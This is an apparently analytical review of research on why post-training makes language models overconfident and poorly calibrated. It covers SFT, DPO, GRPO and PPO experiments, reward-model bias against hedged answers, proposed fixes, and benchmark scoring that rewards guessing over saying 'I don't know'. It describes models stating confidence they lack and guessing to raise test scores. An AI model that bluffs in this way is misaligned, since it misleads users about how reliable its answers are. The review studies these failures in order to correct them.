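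A short return to a proper scoring rule restored calibration, which fits the objective view. But a repair can work without reversing the cause of the damage, and the experiment does not test whether the habit spreads from pairs of written answers to single letters. There is some reason to doubt that it does. In the 2024 experiments, the starting model usually favoured one of two sampled answers almost completely. Xiao and colleagues suspected differences in length, since a long answer has a far lower probability than a short one. The letters A to D are all one token long, so length cannot cause a collapse there.

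Xiao and colleagues chose these four models because they were poorly calibrated. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent in their tests. Their figures therefore show how bad the problem can get, but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Training with cross-entropy does not always keep a model calibrated either. In a second version of the repair, the model also learned to predict the text of the questions. Accuracy reached about 90%, but calibration was poor until the researchers added a term that penalised miscalibration directly. Overfitting may be the reason. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers stop pretraining a language model before its loss on unseen text starts to rise, but often train image classifiers past that point, and those classifiers can be severely overconfident. The argument from proper scoring rules applies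 to new questions only while the loss on those questions is still falling.

### Three objectives on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), published in March by researchers at Amazon, makes a more direct comparison. It first explains why four training methods should differ in calibration. SFT fits the model's probabilities to the frequencies in its data. PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) raise the probability of answers that score better than expected, and enough updates will turn even a slight advantage into near-certainty. Unlike PPO, GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. DPO considers only how far the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one, so its loss never penalizes a probability for becoming too high.

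The researchers tested SFT, GRPO and DPO but not PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. All three runs started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmarks. They measured token confidence on the classification tasks. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

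| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Their figures support this only for DPO, and only on AUC. ECE fell after both methods. They attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for a model that is nearly always certain. Higher accuracy could account for 2.4 points of the 2.8-point fall after GRPO, but only 3.1 points of the 4.6-point fall after DPO.

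The starting model was already poorly calibrated because it had been through reinforcement learning. SFT restored its calibration, but GRPO and DPO mostly did not. Because of this starting point, the experiment cannot show that GRPO or DPO would harm a well-calibrated SFT model. The Mistral-7B comparison addresses that question.

The detailed results for trivia are better evidence for the objective view than the averages are. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, and in the GRPO run the model earned 1 point for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Replying "Yes" every time earns 0.60 points on average, while replying "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" otherwise earns 0.52. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on "Yes" when the chance is above 50% and on "No" when it is below.

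GRPO produced almost exactly that. The researchers sorted each model's trivia answers by confidence and divided them into tenths. These are the middle ones, with the share of answers that were right and the model's average confidence in them:

| Tenth of answers | Starting model | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 24% right, confidence 0.23 | 17% right, confidence 0.00 | 15% right, confidence 0.23 |
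| Fourth | 34% right, confidence 0.98 | 30% right, confidence 0.00 | 23% right, confidence 0.31 |
| Fifth | 45% right, confidence 1.00 | 44% right, confidence 0.01 | 44% right, confidence 0.46 |
| Sixth | 59% right, confidence 1.00 | 67% right, confidence 0.96 | 64% right, confidence 0.64 |
| Seventh | 74% right, confidence 1.00 | 79% right, confidence 1.00 | 81% right, confidence 0.78 |

The starting model switched from very low to very high confidence when about 30% of its answers were right. GRPO moved the switch to about 50% but left the confidence all-or-nothing, because the reward encouraged extreme confidence in whichever verdict was more likely. Part of the error after GRPO was underconfidence, since the model gave a confidence of 0.01 to answers that were right 44% of the time. SFT on the same examples produced confidence that rose with accuracy.

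All-or-nothing confidence is also harder to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents when the model's confidence in its first answer falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to only 31% with the starting model, but from 2% to 84% with the SFT model. An operator using the SFT model could therefore choose how often the system looked up documents.

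None of these runs used human preferences. The GRPO reward was based on whether answers matched known solutions, and the rejected answers for DPO were random wrong labels or empty replies. The GRPO run also used a KL penalty coefficient of only 0.001. With that coefficient, an average advantage of 0.4 would multiply the odds by e⁴⁰⁰ at the optimum, so the length of training limited the model's confidence far more than the penalty did. The experiment is good evidence about what the objectives do, but a developer who uses a larger penalty and a reward model may see a smaller effect.

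### Where the objective leaves the outcome open

The theory permits miscalibration after preference training but does not require it. Nakkiran and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect calibration in models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but that nothing in their theory rules calibration out. If every answer to a question has the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for each answer and confidence does not change. If the starting model is underconfident, a reward that favours its more likely answers will improve its calibration. The theory therefore does not predict how much calibration a given assistant should lose, and it is equally consistent with the small loss in Llama 3.1 70B and the much larger one in Gemma 3 4B.

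Calibration can also fail when the objective has not changed. Nakkiran's base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the most common final answer among the 50 samples was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of them. The theory explains this, since a model can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Changing the objective is therefore only one way to lose calibration, and the theory gives no reason to expect good calibration from an assistant that reasons at length, whatever its training. When the tuned models reasoned, they were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder problems, so reward training does not always produce overconfidence.

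The formula for the optimum also does not reliably predict what training does in practice. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 models with random rewards between 0 and 1. Random rewards favour no answer on average, so the optimum is the starting model, but the models changed a great deal. With 10,000 varied prompts, their output entropy rose, meaning they spread probability over more tokens, and their abilities collapsed. With only 100 mathematics prompts, the entropy of the SFT checkpoint fell slightly, while its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 86% to about 32%.

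Clay and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the model learning from its own samples. Answers the model already favours come up more often, so they receive more of the random rewards. The study did not measure calibration, and no developer would train an assistant this way. Still, the results show that reinforcement learning can make a model either more or less certain for reasons the formula leaves out, such as the range of prompts. With a narrow range, the model became more certain on mathematics as it became much less accurate, although the training rewarded neither change.

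The objective produces overconfidence in the way the formula describes only if rewards differ between answers with different meanings and are higher for the answer the model is already more likely to give. Rewards for correctness meet both conditions if the starting model is calibrated, because its more likely answers are right more often. Rewards for tone or layout may meet neither. If raters prefer "The capital is Canberra" to "Canberra", and prefer "The capital is Sydney" to "Sydney" by the same margin, training will change how the model phrases its answer but not the odds between the two cities. The effect of human feedback on calibration therefore depends on what raters reward when they cannot tell which answer is right.

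## The view that raters and reward models prefer confident answers

Preference training makes a model more likely to write whatever scores well. If confident answers score well whether or not they are right, the model will learn to sound confident. On this view, the bias starts with human raters, who mark down expressions of doubt. Reward models learn the bias from the raters' choices, and the language model then stops expressing doubt.

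### How raters treat doubt

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how tone affects ratings by giving several language models hidden instructions. One was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Separate groups of crowdworkers then judged 1,500 of these texts, one group for overall quality, one for errors and one for assertiveness. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious texts got the lowest quality ratings.

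Hosking and colleagues say the direction of causation is hard to determine, because a good answer may also seem more assertive to people. The hidden instructions help because they changed the tone deliberately, but they also changed other things. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lowered quality scores more than any other fault in the paper's first experiment. A hesitant product description is also a worse one, so a lower score for it need not be a bias. However, the raters missed more factual errors in assertive texts, so they could reward a false answer without intending to.

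In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same bias in four public preference datasets, one of them synthetic, that developers use for training. They found that raters marked down doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") but did not favour emphatic certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). Doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Certainty was also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain statements 9% more often than answers that expressed certainty or doubt.

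A model can sound surer just by leaving out expressions of doubt, because people read a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 participants, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but relied on answers that expressed doubt about 10% of the time.

The gaps in the preference data are small, and the counts do not control for correctness. If models express doubt more often when they don't know the answer, even a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject doubtful answers more often. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests showing raters pairs of equally assertive answers, so that tone cannot affect the choice. Comparing a model trained on these pairs with one trained on ordinary pairs would also show how much the raters' bias affects the trained model.

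Training can amplify even a small bias. Suppose raters choose a plainly worded answer over one that expresses doubt 54.5% of the time, a gap of 9 percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward difference of log(0.545/0.455), or 0.18. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of plain wording by e^1.8, or about 6. A model that had expressed doubt in half its answers would then express it in 14%.

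### The same bias in reward models

The bias looks much stronger in a reward model than in its training data. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which its developers had trained on the same four datasets. They asked for the capitals of various countries and varied the wording of the reply. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful wording implies that people would choose the plain wording 99.7% of the time.

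Some of this exaggeration comes from the test, because its replies differed almost only in wording, while the pairs that raters compared differed in many other ways that could outweigh wording. But the language model trains on the reward model's scores, so the exaggerated penalty is the one that affects it.

Leng and colleagues studied numerical confidence instead of phrases. They first compared two public models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, to the instruction-tuned versions from before preference training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The instruction-tuned versions spread their ratings over the scale, while the preference-trained models put most of theirs at the top. The pattern was similar on five other datasets.

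Leng and colleagues then tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers with high confidence ratings. They used RewardBench, a test set for reward models that pairs a good answer to each prompt with a worse one. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating and attached a random number to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The table shows the results for ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, and for Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model that also works as a reward model because DPO makes its probabilities an implicit reward.

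| How often the reward model prefers | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| the good answer to the bad one, with no ratings | 92% | 75% |
| high to low confidence on the same good answer | 97% | 60% |
| high to low confidence on the same bad answer | 87% | 59% |
| the good answer with low confidence to the bad one with high | 41% | 64% |

ArmoRM scored bad answers higher with a high confidence rating than with a low one in 2,598 cases, and the reverse in 374. When the good answer had a low confidence rating and the bad answer a high one, it usually scored the bad answer higher. The confidence rating therefore usually outweighed the difference in quality, which ArmoRM had detected in 92% of the pairs.

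The DPO model's preference for high ratings was much weaker, and it is not independent evidence about the cause. A DPO model's implicit reward reflects how much training raised an answer's probability, so this preference only confirms that training made high ratings more likely. The comparison of models before and after training had already shown that.

Leng and colleagues repeated the test on more reward models and found the same bias toward confident answers in each, to varying degrees. The bias was weaker when they attached confidence scores to the answers but left out the instruction asking for them.

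### Reward models since 2025

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then led the public ranking on RewardBench 2. It compared answers introduced by "The answer is" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", using four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. *BiasReducer*, published in September 2026, still lists hedging among the biases that developers need to correct.

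Newer results on explicit confidence labels are more mixed. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured whether the label a reward model preferred correlated with its ability to identify the right answer. A reward model that favoured high confidence whether or not it could identify the right answer would show a correlation of zero. The correlation was 0.001 for the OpenAssistant model, 0.35 for the Skywork model based on Llama, and between 0.07 and 0.27 for the other three. In the better reward models, the preference for high confidence therefore depends partly on whether the model can identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues used words instead of a 0-to-10 scale because some models favoured particular numbers, a bias that may also have affected Leng's test.

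Not all of a reward model's biases come from its raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models trained on the same public preference data and found that the models favoured vague statements and jargon more often than people did. A vague answer makes few definite claims, so these models do not favour confidence in every form.

### Two repairs

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to stop PPO from rewarding high confidence indiscriminately. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. They took about 2,500 preference pairs from each of 12 public datasets, where possible choosing pairs with a clear difference in quality, and made four versions of each pair by attaching a high and a low confidence rating to both answers. The reward model then trains on the loss

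−log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

The first term trains the reward model to score chosen answers higher when they express high confidence, and the second trains it to score rejected answers higher when they express low confidence. PPO-M doesn't need correctness labels because it uses the raters' choices instead. If raters chose a false answer, PPO-M would train the reward model to score that answer higher when it expresses high confidence.

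PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses it. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, scores the rest to get r′, and compares r′ with a running average of recent scores. The final reward is

r = r′ + w(r′ − average)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and w sets the strength of the adjustment. With w = 2 and an average of 0.4, a good answer with r′ = 1.0 and a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 1.0 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.48. The table shows how the reward changes with quality and confidence.

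| Answer | Score without rating (r′) | Reward at s = 0.9 | Reward at s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.48 | 0.64 |
| Poor | −0.2 | −0.68 | 0.16 |

High confidence now increases the reward only when the answer scores above average. The reward still encourages extreme ratings because it is linear in s. Suppose the model assigns its answer a 60% chance of being the good one in the table and a 40% chance of being the poor one. A stated confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.54, while 1.0 gives 0.64. Stating certainty therefore maximizes the expected reward, as it would with a simple reward for correct verdicts. A reward based on a proper scoring rule would remove that incentive.

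### What the repairs changed

The main result is for Llama3-8B reasoning step by step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. PPO-M lowered ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. When a model is nearly always certain, a gain in accuracy reduces ECE by the same amount, so lower stated confidence accounts for only about 3.7 points of the 6.44-point drop.

The next table averages Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B over six datasets, with the model answering directly. The second PPO run matters most for the argument. Like PPO-M, it included a request for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, but it used the original reward model. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's mean stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every level and is somewhat higher otherwise.

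| Version of Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, the starting model | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 | 0.94 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 | 0.95 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 | 1.00 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 | 0.92 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 | 0.87 |

After PPO with the original reward model and prompts that asked for confidence, the model claimed certainty about almost every answer. On GSM8K, it got 10.5% of its direct answers right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.895 and an AUC of 0.50, the values it would get by rating its confidence in every answer 10 out of 10. Most of this confidence was there before PPO. The SFT model's accuracy and ECE on the same problems already added up to 0.98, which suggests an average confidence of about 98%, so the reward model's bias can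 explain only the small rise from there to complete certainty.

PPO on ordinary prompts did far less harm. With Llama3-8B, it mostly improved calibration compared with the SFT model, although Leng and colleagues write that it worsened it. ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons across the six datasets, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. Confidence rose slightly, but accuracy usually rose more. For Mistral-7B answering directly, ECE rose on five of the six datasets, by less than 2 points each time.

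The repairs helped most on easier questions. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C lowered ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, and on SciQ, a set of school science questions, PPO-M lowered it from 0.068 to 0.027. On GSM8K, when the model had to answer without reasoning, PPO-M lowered ECE only from 0.884 to 0.839. On professional questions from MMLU, PPO-M made almost no difference when the model reasoned first (0.433 against 0.431).

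AUC hardly changed with either repair. The models gave lower confidence ratings overall but were no better at rating their wrong answers below their right ones. A version for DPO, which trains the language model directly on answers with confidence ratings attached, raised average AUC from 0.56 to 0.66 for Mistral-7B reasoning step by step.

Stronger correction also slightly lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The score fell from 8.03 to 7.87 as w in PPO-C rose from 0.5 to 2.

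### Whether the bias causes the overconfidence

PPO-M and the run with the original reward model used the same prompts and started from the same checkpoint, so the difference between them shows that a reward model's treatment of confidence ratings can change the confidence a language model states. It doesn't show that this happens in ordinary RLHF, where prompts seldom ask for ratings. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no prompts that request a confidence score and no answers that include one. In the ordinary PPO run, almost none of the answers the reward model scored contained ratings, so any increase in stated confidence must have carried over from other kinds of answers.

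The success of the repairs is weak evidence about the original cause. Besides removing a bias, both repairs reward low confidence on poor answers, which would reduce overconfidence whatever its cause. A cleaner test would make the reward ignore stated confidence, as PPO-C would with w = 0. Leng and colleagues did not report that setting, but they tried w = 0.5. Average ECE was then 0.410, almost the same as after ordinary PPO, and accuracy plus ECE was 0.95. Removing the reward for high ratings kept the model from becoming completely certain but left it about as confident as it was before PPO.

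Fein and colleagues came closer to removing the bias without adding an opposite one. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They removed this direction from the activations before scoring. The reward models then scored direct wording higher when they could identify the right answer and hedged wording higher when they could not. Their accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The method was less reliable for confidence labels. At full strength, it cut the best model's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, which suggests that the preference for high confidence contained useful information.

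Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the repaired reward models, so the effect of the repairs on an assistant is unknown. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards others. This may already have happened with length. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained on data meant to remove a preference for long answers, penalised long correct answers instead.

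Comparisons of how models at different training stages express certainty in words give this view some support. Zhou and colleagues asked three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family to state their certainty in words. The base and instruction-tuned models expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, though the chat models had supervised training as well as RLHF. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good. They call this evidence preliminary.

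The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested and the language models that Leng and colleagues trained all have at most 8 billion parameters. The higher correlations for some of the newer models suggest that a larger reward model might be better at identifying which answers deserve confidence, but size alone may not help. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, trained on the same data from different base models, had correlations of 0.35 and 0.18.

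A preference for plain wording over hedged wording need not change the relative probabilities a model gives to two answers, so it cannot by itself explain why assistants are worse calibrated than base models on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter.

Most of the error began before preference training, even for stated confidence. Before any PPO, Llama3-8B stated an average confidence of up to 94% on the six datasets but got 51% of the answers right.

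## The view that imitation training and test scoring do most of the damage

Llama3-8B stated confidence levels far above its accuracy before any preference training, which suggests that overconfidence blamed on human feedback arises elsewhere. One of the two main suspected causes is instruction tuning, in which the model imitates people or larger models that often know more than it does. The other is that most tests developers use to compare models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses will score higher.

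### Learning assurance from someone who knows

Suppose a contractor writes example answers to questions about when bridges opened. She looks up each date and has no reason to doubt it, so she writes unhedged answers such as "It opened in 1932". The model can recall the date for 40 of every 100 bridges. For each of the other 60, it spreads its probability evenly over ten years, one of which is right.

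In instruction tuning, the model's loss falls as it gives the contractor's text a higher probability. Her answers always begin "It opened in", so the model learns to begin that way whether or not it can give the correct date. If the model hedged by giving her opening a probability of 0.4 instead of 1, its loss on that example would rise by 0.92.

After training, the model answers a question about an unfamiliar bridge by writing "It opened in" and picking one of ten candidate years. It gets about 46 of every 100 dates right, but it words its answers the same way as the contractor, who was right every time. If she had ended each answer with "99% sure", the model would have copied that too, and its stated confidence would be 53 percentage points too high.

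More generally, let h stand for whatever the demonstrator knew and the model does not. A model that imitates perfectly gives each text the probability

P(text) = Σ P(text | h) P(h),

summed over the possible values of h. Sampling from this is equivalent to picking a plausible h at random and then writing as confidently as someone who had checked it. The mismatch can also run the other way, since a model that knows more than its demonstrator will copy doubts it doesn't need. A larger model has fewer gaps in its knowledge, but it will still bluff wherever a demonstrator knows something it doesn't.

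This has some experimental support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on facts new to it could at first reduce its false statements but later increased them.

The argument applies to wording and stated confidence, but not to token or sampled confidence. When the model is asked for the date of an unfamiliar bridge, it still gives each of ten years a probability of 10%, and each is right 10% of the time, so both of those measures stay calibrated. Imitation could therefore explain why an instruction-tuned model states 94% confidence when it is right half the time, but it cannot explain why token confidence rises on multiple-choice questions. If instruction tuning also causes that rise, it must do so in some other way.

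### Which stage does the harm

Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction tuning raises the error in token confidence. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, and tested it on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. For instruction tuning they used either Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, or about 11,000 examples that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project. They cut the datasets to the same size when comparing them.

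Instruction tuning generally raised expected calibration error (ECE), while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Alpaca harmed calibration the most. On MMLU, the model trained on the volunteers' examples was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, then got worse with further passes. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more damage because its examples are so alike. They describe this explanation as mostly intuition, though they did find that its answers cluster more tightly in meaning.

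Overfitting could also explain these results, because three passes through a small dataset may continue training after the loss on new text has stopped falling. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones, largely prevented the damage. With LoRA, additional passes often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the Alpaca model for three epochs with PPO, using a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings of answers from three language models. ECE did not rise significantly, and they conclude that RLHF might do no further harm to an instruction-tuned model. But they used LoRA in this stage too, and it may have protected calibration as it had during instruction tuning. A model that is already overconfident also has less room to get worse. And since GPT-4 ranked the answers, the experiment did not test the effect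 of human judgement.

The comparison of three Mistral-7B versions by Nakkiran and colleagues points the other way, with SFT leaving calibration nearly intact and DPO damaging it. There are several possible reasons for the disagreement:

- Zhu and colleagues measured token confidence, and Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampled confidence. The two can move apart during SFT. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that SFT tends to push token probabilities towards overconfidence relative to the quality of the answers, and pushes measures based on the consistency of a model's outputs towards underconfidence.
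- The instruction data differed. Synthetic data alone is an unlikely explanation, because the Mistral checkpoints come from the Zephyr project, whose paper describes its own method as distillation, meaning that a model learns from a stronger model's output. The variety of the examples and the number of passes may matter more.
- The preference stage may have been stronger in the Mistral line. Neither comparison controls for how far preference training moved the model from its SFT checkpoint.
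- DPO may do more harm than PPO. However, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that the two narrowed a model's range of likely continuations by similar amounts on a story-writing task, after SFT had already caused the largest drop. That study measured variety, which can fall without any loss of calibration.

SFT can also worsen the calibration of sampled confidence. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. Models whose reasoning training consisted only of SFT or only of reinforcement learning were worse calibrated than their counterparts, but models trained with both were better calibrated.

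SFT can also improve calibration, depending on what it teaches. It did in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found much better calibration after SFT than after GRPO, even on unfamiliar data. But both studies used SFT to teach the correct answers to particular tasks. Learning the frequencies of correct labels is different from learning to write like an assistant, so these results do not show that ordinary instruction tuning is harmless to calibration.

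Huang and colleagues tested one model at every stage of training, starting from Llama 3.1 8B and continuing through the public Tülu 3 checkpoints. They used the short-answer questions from their main comparison. The table again counts confident errors (wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95). The base model's figure is calculated from the reported 13.7-fold increase between it and the final model.

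| Stage | Confident errors | Added by this stage | Multiple of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 62 | – | – |
| After SFT | 258 | 196 | 4.2 |
| After DPO | 621 | 363 | 2.4 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 231 | 1.4 |

SFT caused the largest proportional increase in errors, and DPO caused the largest absolute increase. Answer length hardly changed between the three tuned versions, so DPO and RLVR did not raise confidence just by padding answers with predictable words. The counts don't show what share of confident answers were wrong at each stage, so they may overstate the loss of calibration. Still, neither SFT nor DPO looks harmless in this model line. Zhu's finding that preference training did no harm and the Mistral result that SFT did almost none may depend on the training recipe.

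A better experiment would start from one base model and tune it on two sets of examples, one unrestricted and one limited to facts the base model already knows. Each tuned model would then get further SFT, DPO or PPO, with all parameters trained and each run stopped at the same KL divergence from its starting point. The researchers would measure token, stated and sampled confidence at every checkpoint, using the same plain prompt because the chat format alone raises confidence. If the imitation argument is right, the model tuned only on familiar facts should state its confidence much more accurately than the other model. If the preference objective causes the damage, DPO and PPO should worsen calibration more than further SFT does at the same KL divergence. None of the studies above has all these controls.

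For models that reason at length, the timing of confidence measurements also matters. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that SFT was particularly good at preserving useful confidence information during reasoning, while reinforcement learning gave the most useful confidence scores for completed chains of reasoning. Testing only the final answer could therefore make SFT look worse than it is.

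### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech ask why models still guess after developers have trained them not to. Their explanation starts with pretraining, which they prove leads to some false statements even if the training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

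These errors are avoidable. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and write "I don't know" to everything else. But its answers would not match the distribution of the training text, and Kalai and colleagues define calibration as a limited form of that match. By their definition, a model that never makes a false statement must be miscalibrated. Losing this kind of calibration can therefore be an improvement, if the loss comes from the model declining to answer instead of guessing.

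Proponents of this view argue that test scoring discourages models from declining to answer. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by writing "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on them, gets 4 right and 36 wrong, and scores 64. The second model ranks higher on a leaderboard because the test deducts no points for wrong answers.

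Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. "I don't know" could earn some credit there, but possibly less than an only fair answer containing false statements.

### How a penalty changes the best policy

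Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model so in the question. The instructions would tell it to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula and would put the threshold at two thirds.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance it would gain 0.2 and should answer.

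| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the cautious model in the leaderboard example still scores 60, but the one that guesses falls from 64 to 28. Any penalty above one ninth of a point would put the cautious model ahead.

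A single threshold has a weakness as a training reward. At t = 0.75, the model gains nothing by distinguishing a 76% chance from a 99% chance, since it should answer in both cases. Kalai and colleagues say the thresholds could even be random, and that would fix the problem. To simplify the arithmetic, multiply every score by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. The best policy stays the same. Now draw t evenly between 0 and 1, and let the model answer whenever its confidence q is above t. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is

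∫₀^q (y − t) dt = yq − q²/2.

If the model is right with probability p, the expected score is pq − q²/2, which is highest at q = p. Up to a constant, this is half the Brier score with its sign reversed. Varying the threshold therefore turns a test of when to abstain into a proper scoring rule.

### Does scoring cause overconfidence?

Kalai and colleagues support their claim about scoring with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but not with a training experiment. A benchmark score can affect training only indirectly, when developers choose data, rewards and checkpoints that raise it. That seems likely in a competitive industry, but nobody has measured how much of an assistant's overconfidence comes from it.

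The effect is easier to test when right-or-wrong scoring is itself the training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, with and without an extra reward for calibration. Accuracy was 61.7% without the extra reward and 61.3% with it, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.38 to 0.09. Without the extra reward, accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00, which suggests that the model claimed near-certainty throughout. On other datasets, ECE was 0.48 without the extra reward and 0.20 with it. Changing the training reward can therefore improve calibration substantially with little loss of accuracy, but this experiment did not test the effect of leaderboard scoring.

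Another objection is that guessing and overconfidence are different. A model could answer "1932, but I'm only 10% sure" and still earn 0.1 points on average, as long as the grader looks only at the date. Right-or-wrong scoring explains why the model gives a date, but not why it leaves out the doubt. It explains even less about overconfidence on MMLU, where the model has to choose an option and its score depends only on which one it ranks highest. Raising the probability of that option from 0.6 to 0.99 doesn't change the score, so the scoring permits this kind of overconfidence but doesn't encourage it, unless the developer also uses the score as a reinforcement learning reward for sampled answers.

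Human feedback can also reward bluffing. Zhou and colleagues found that raters mark down expressions of doubt, and changing the benchmarks would not stop this. But Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of false statement, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Human feedback may therefore make a model more truthful on some subjects while discouraging it from admitting doubt on others.

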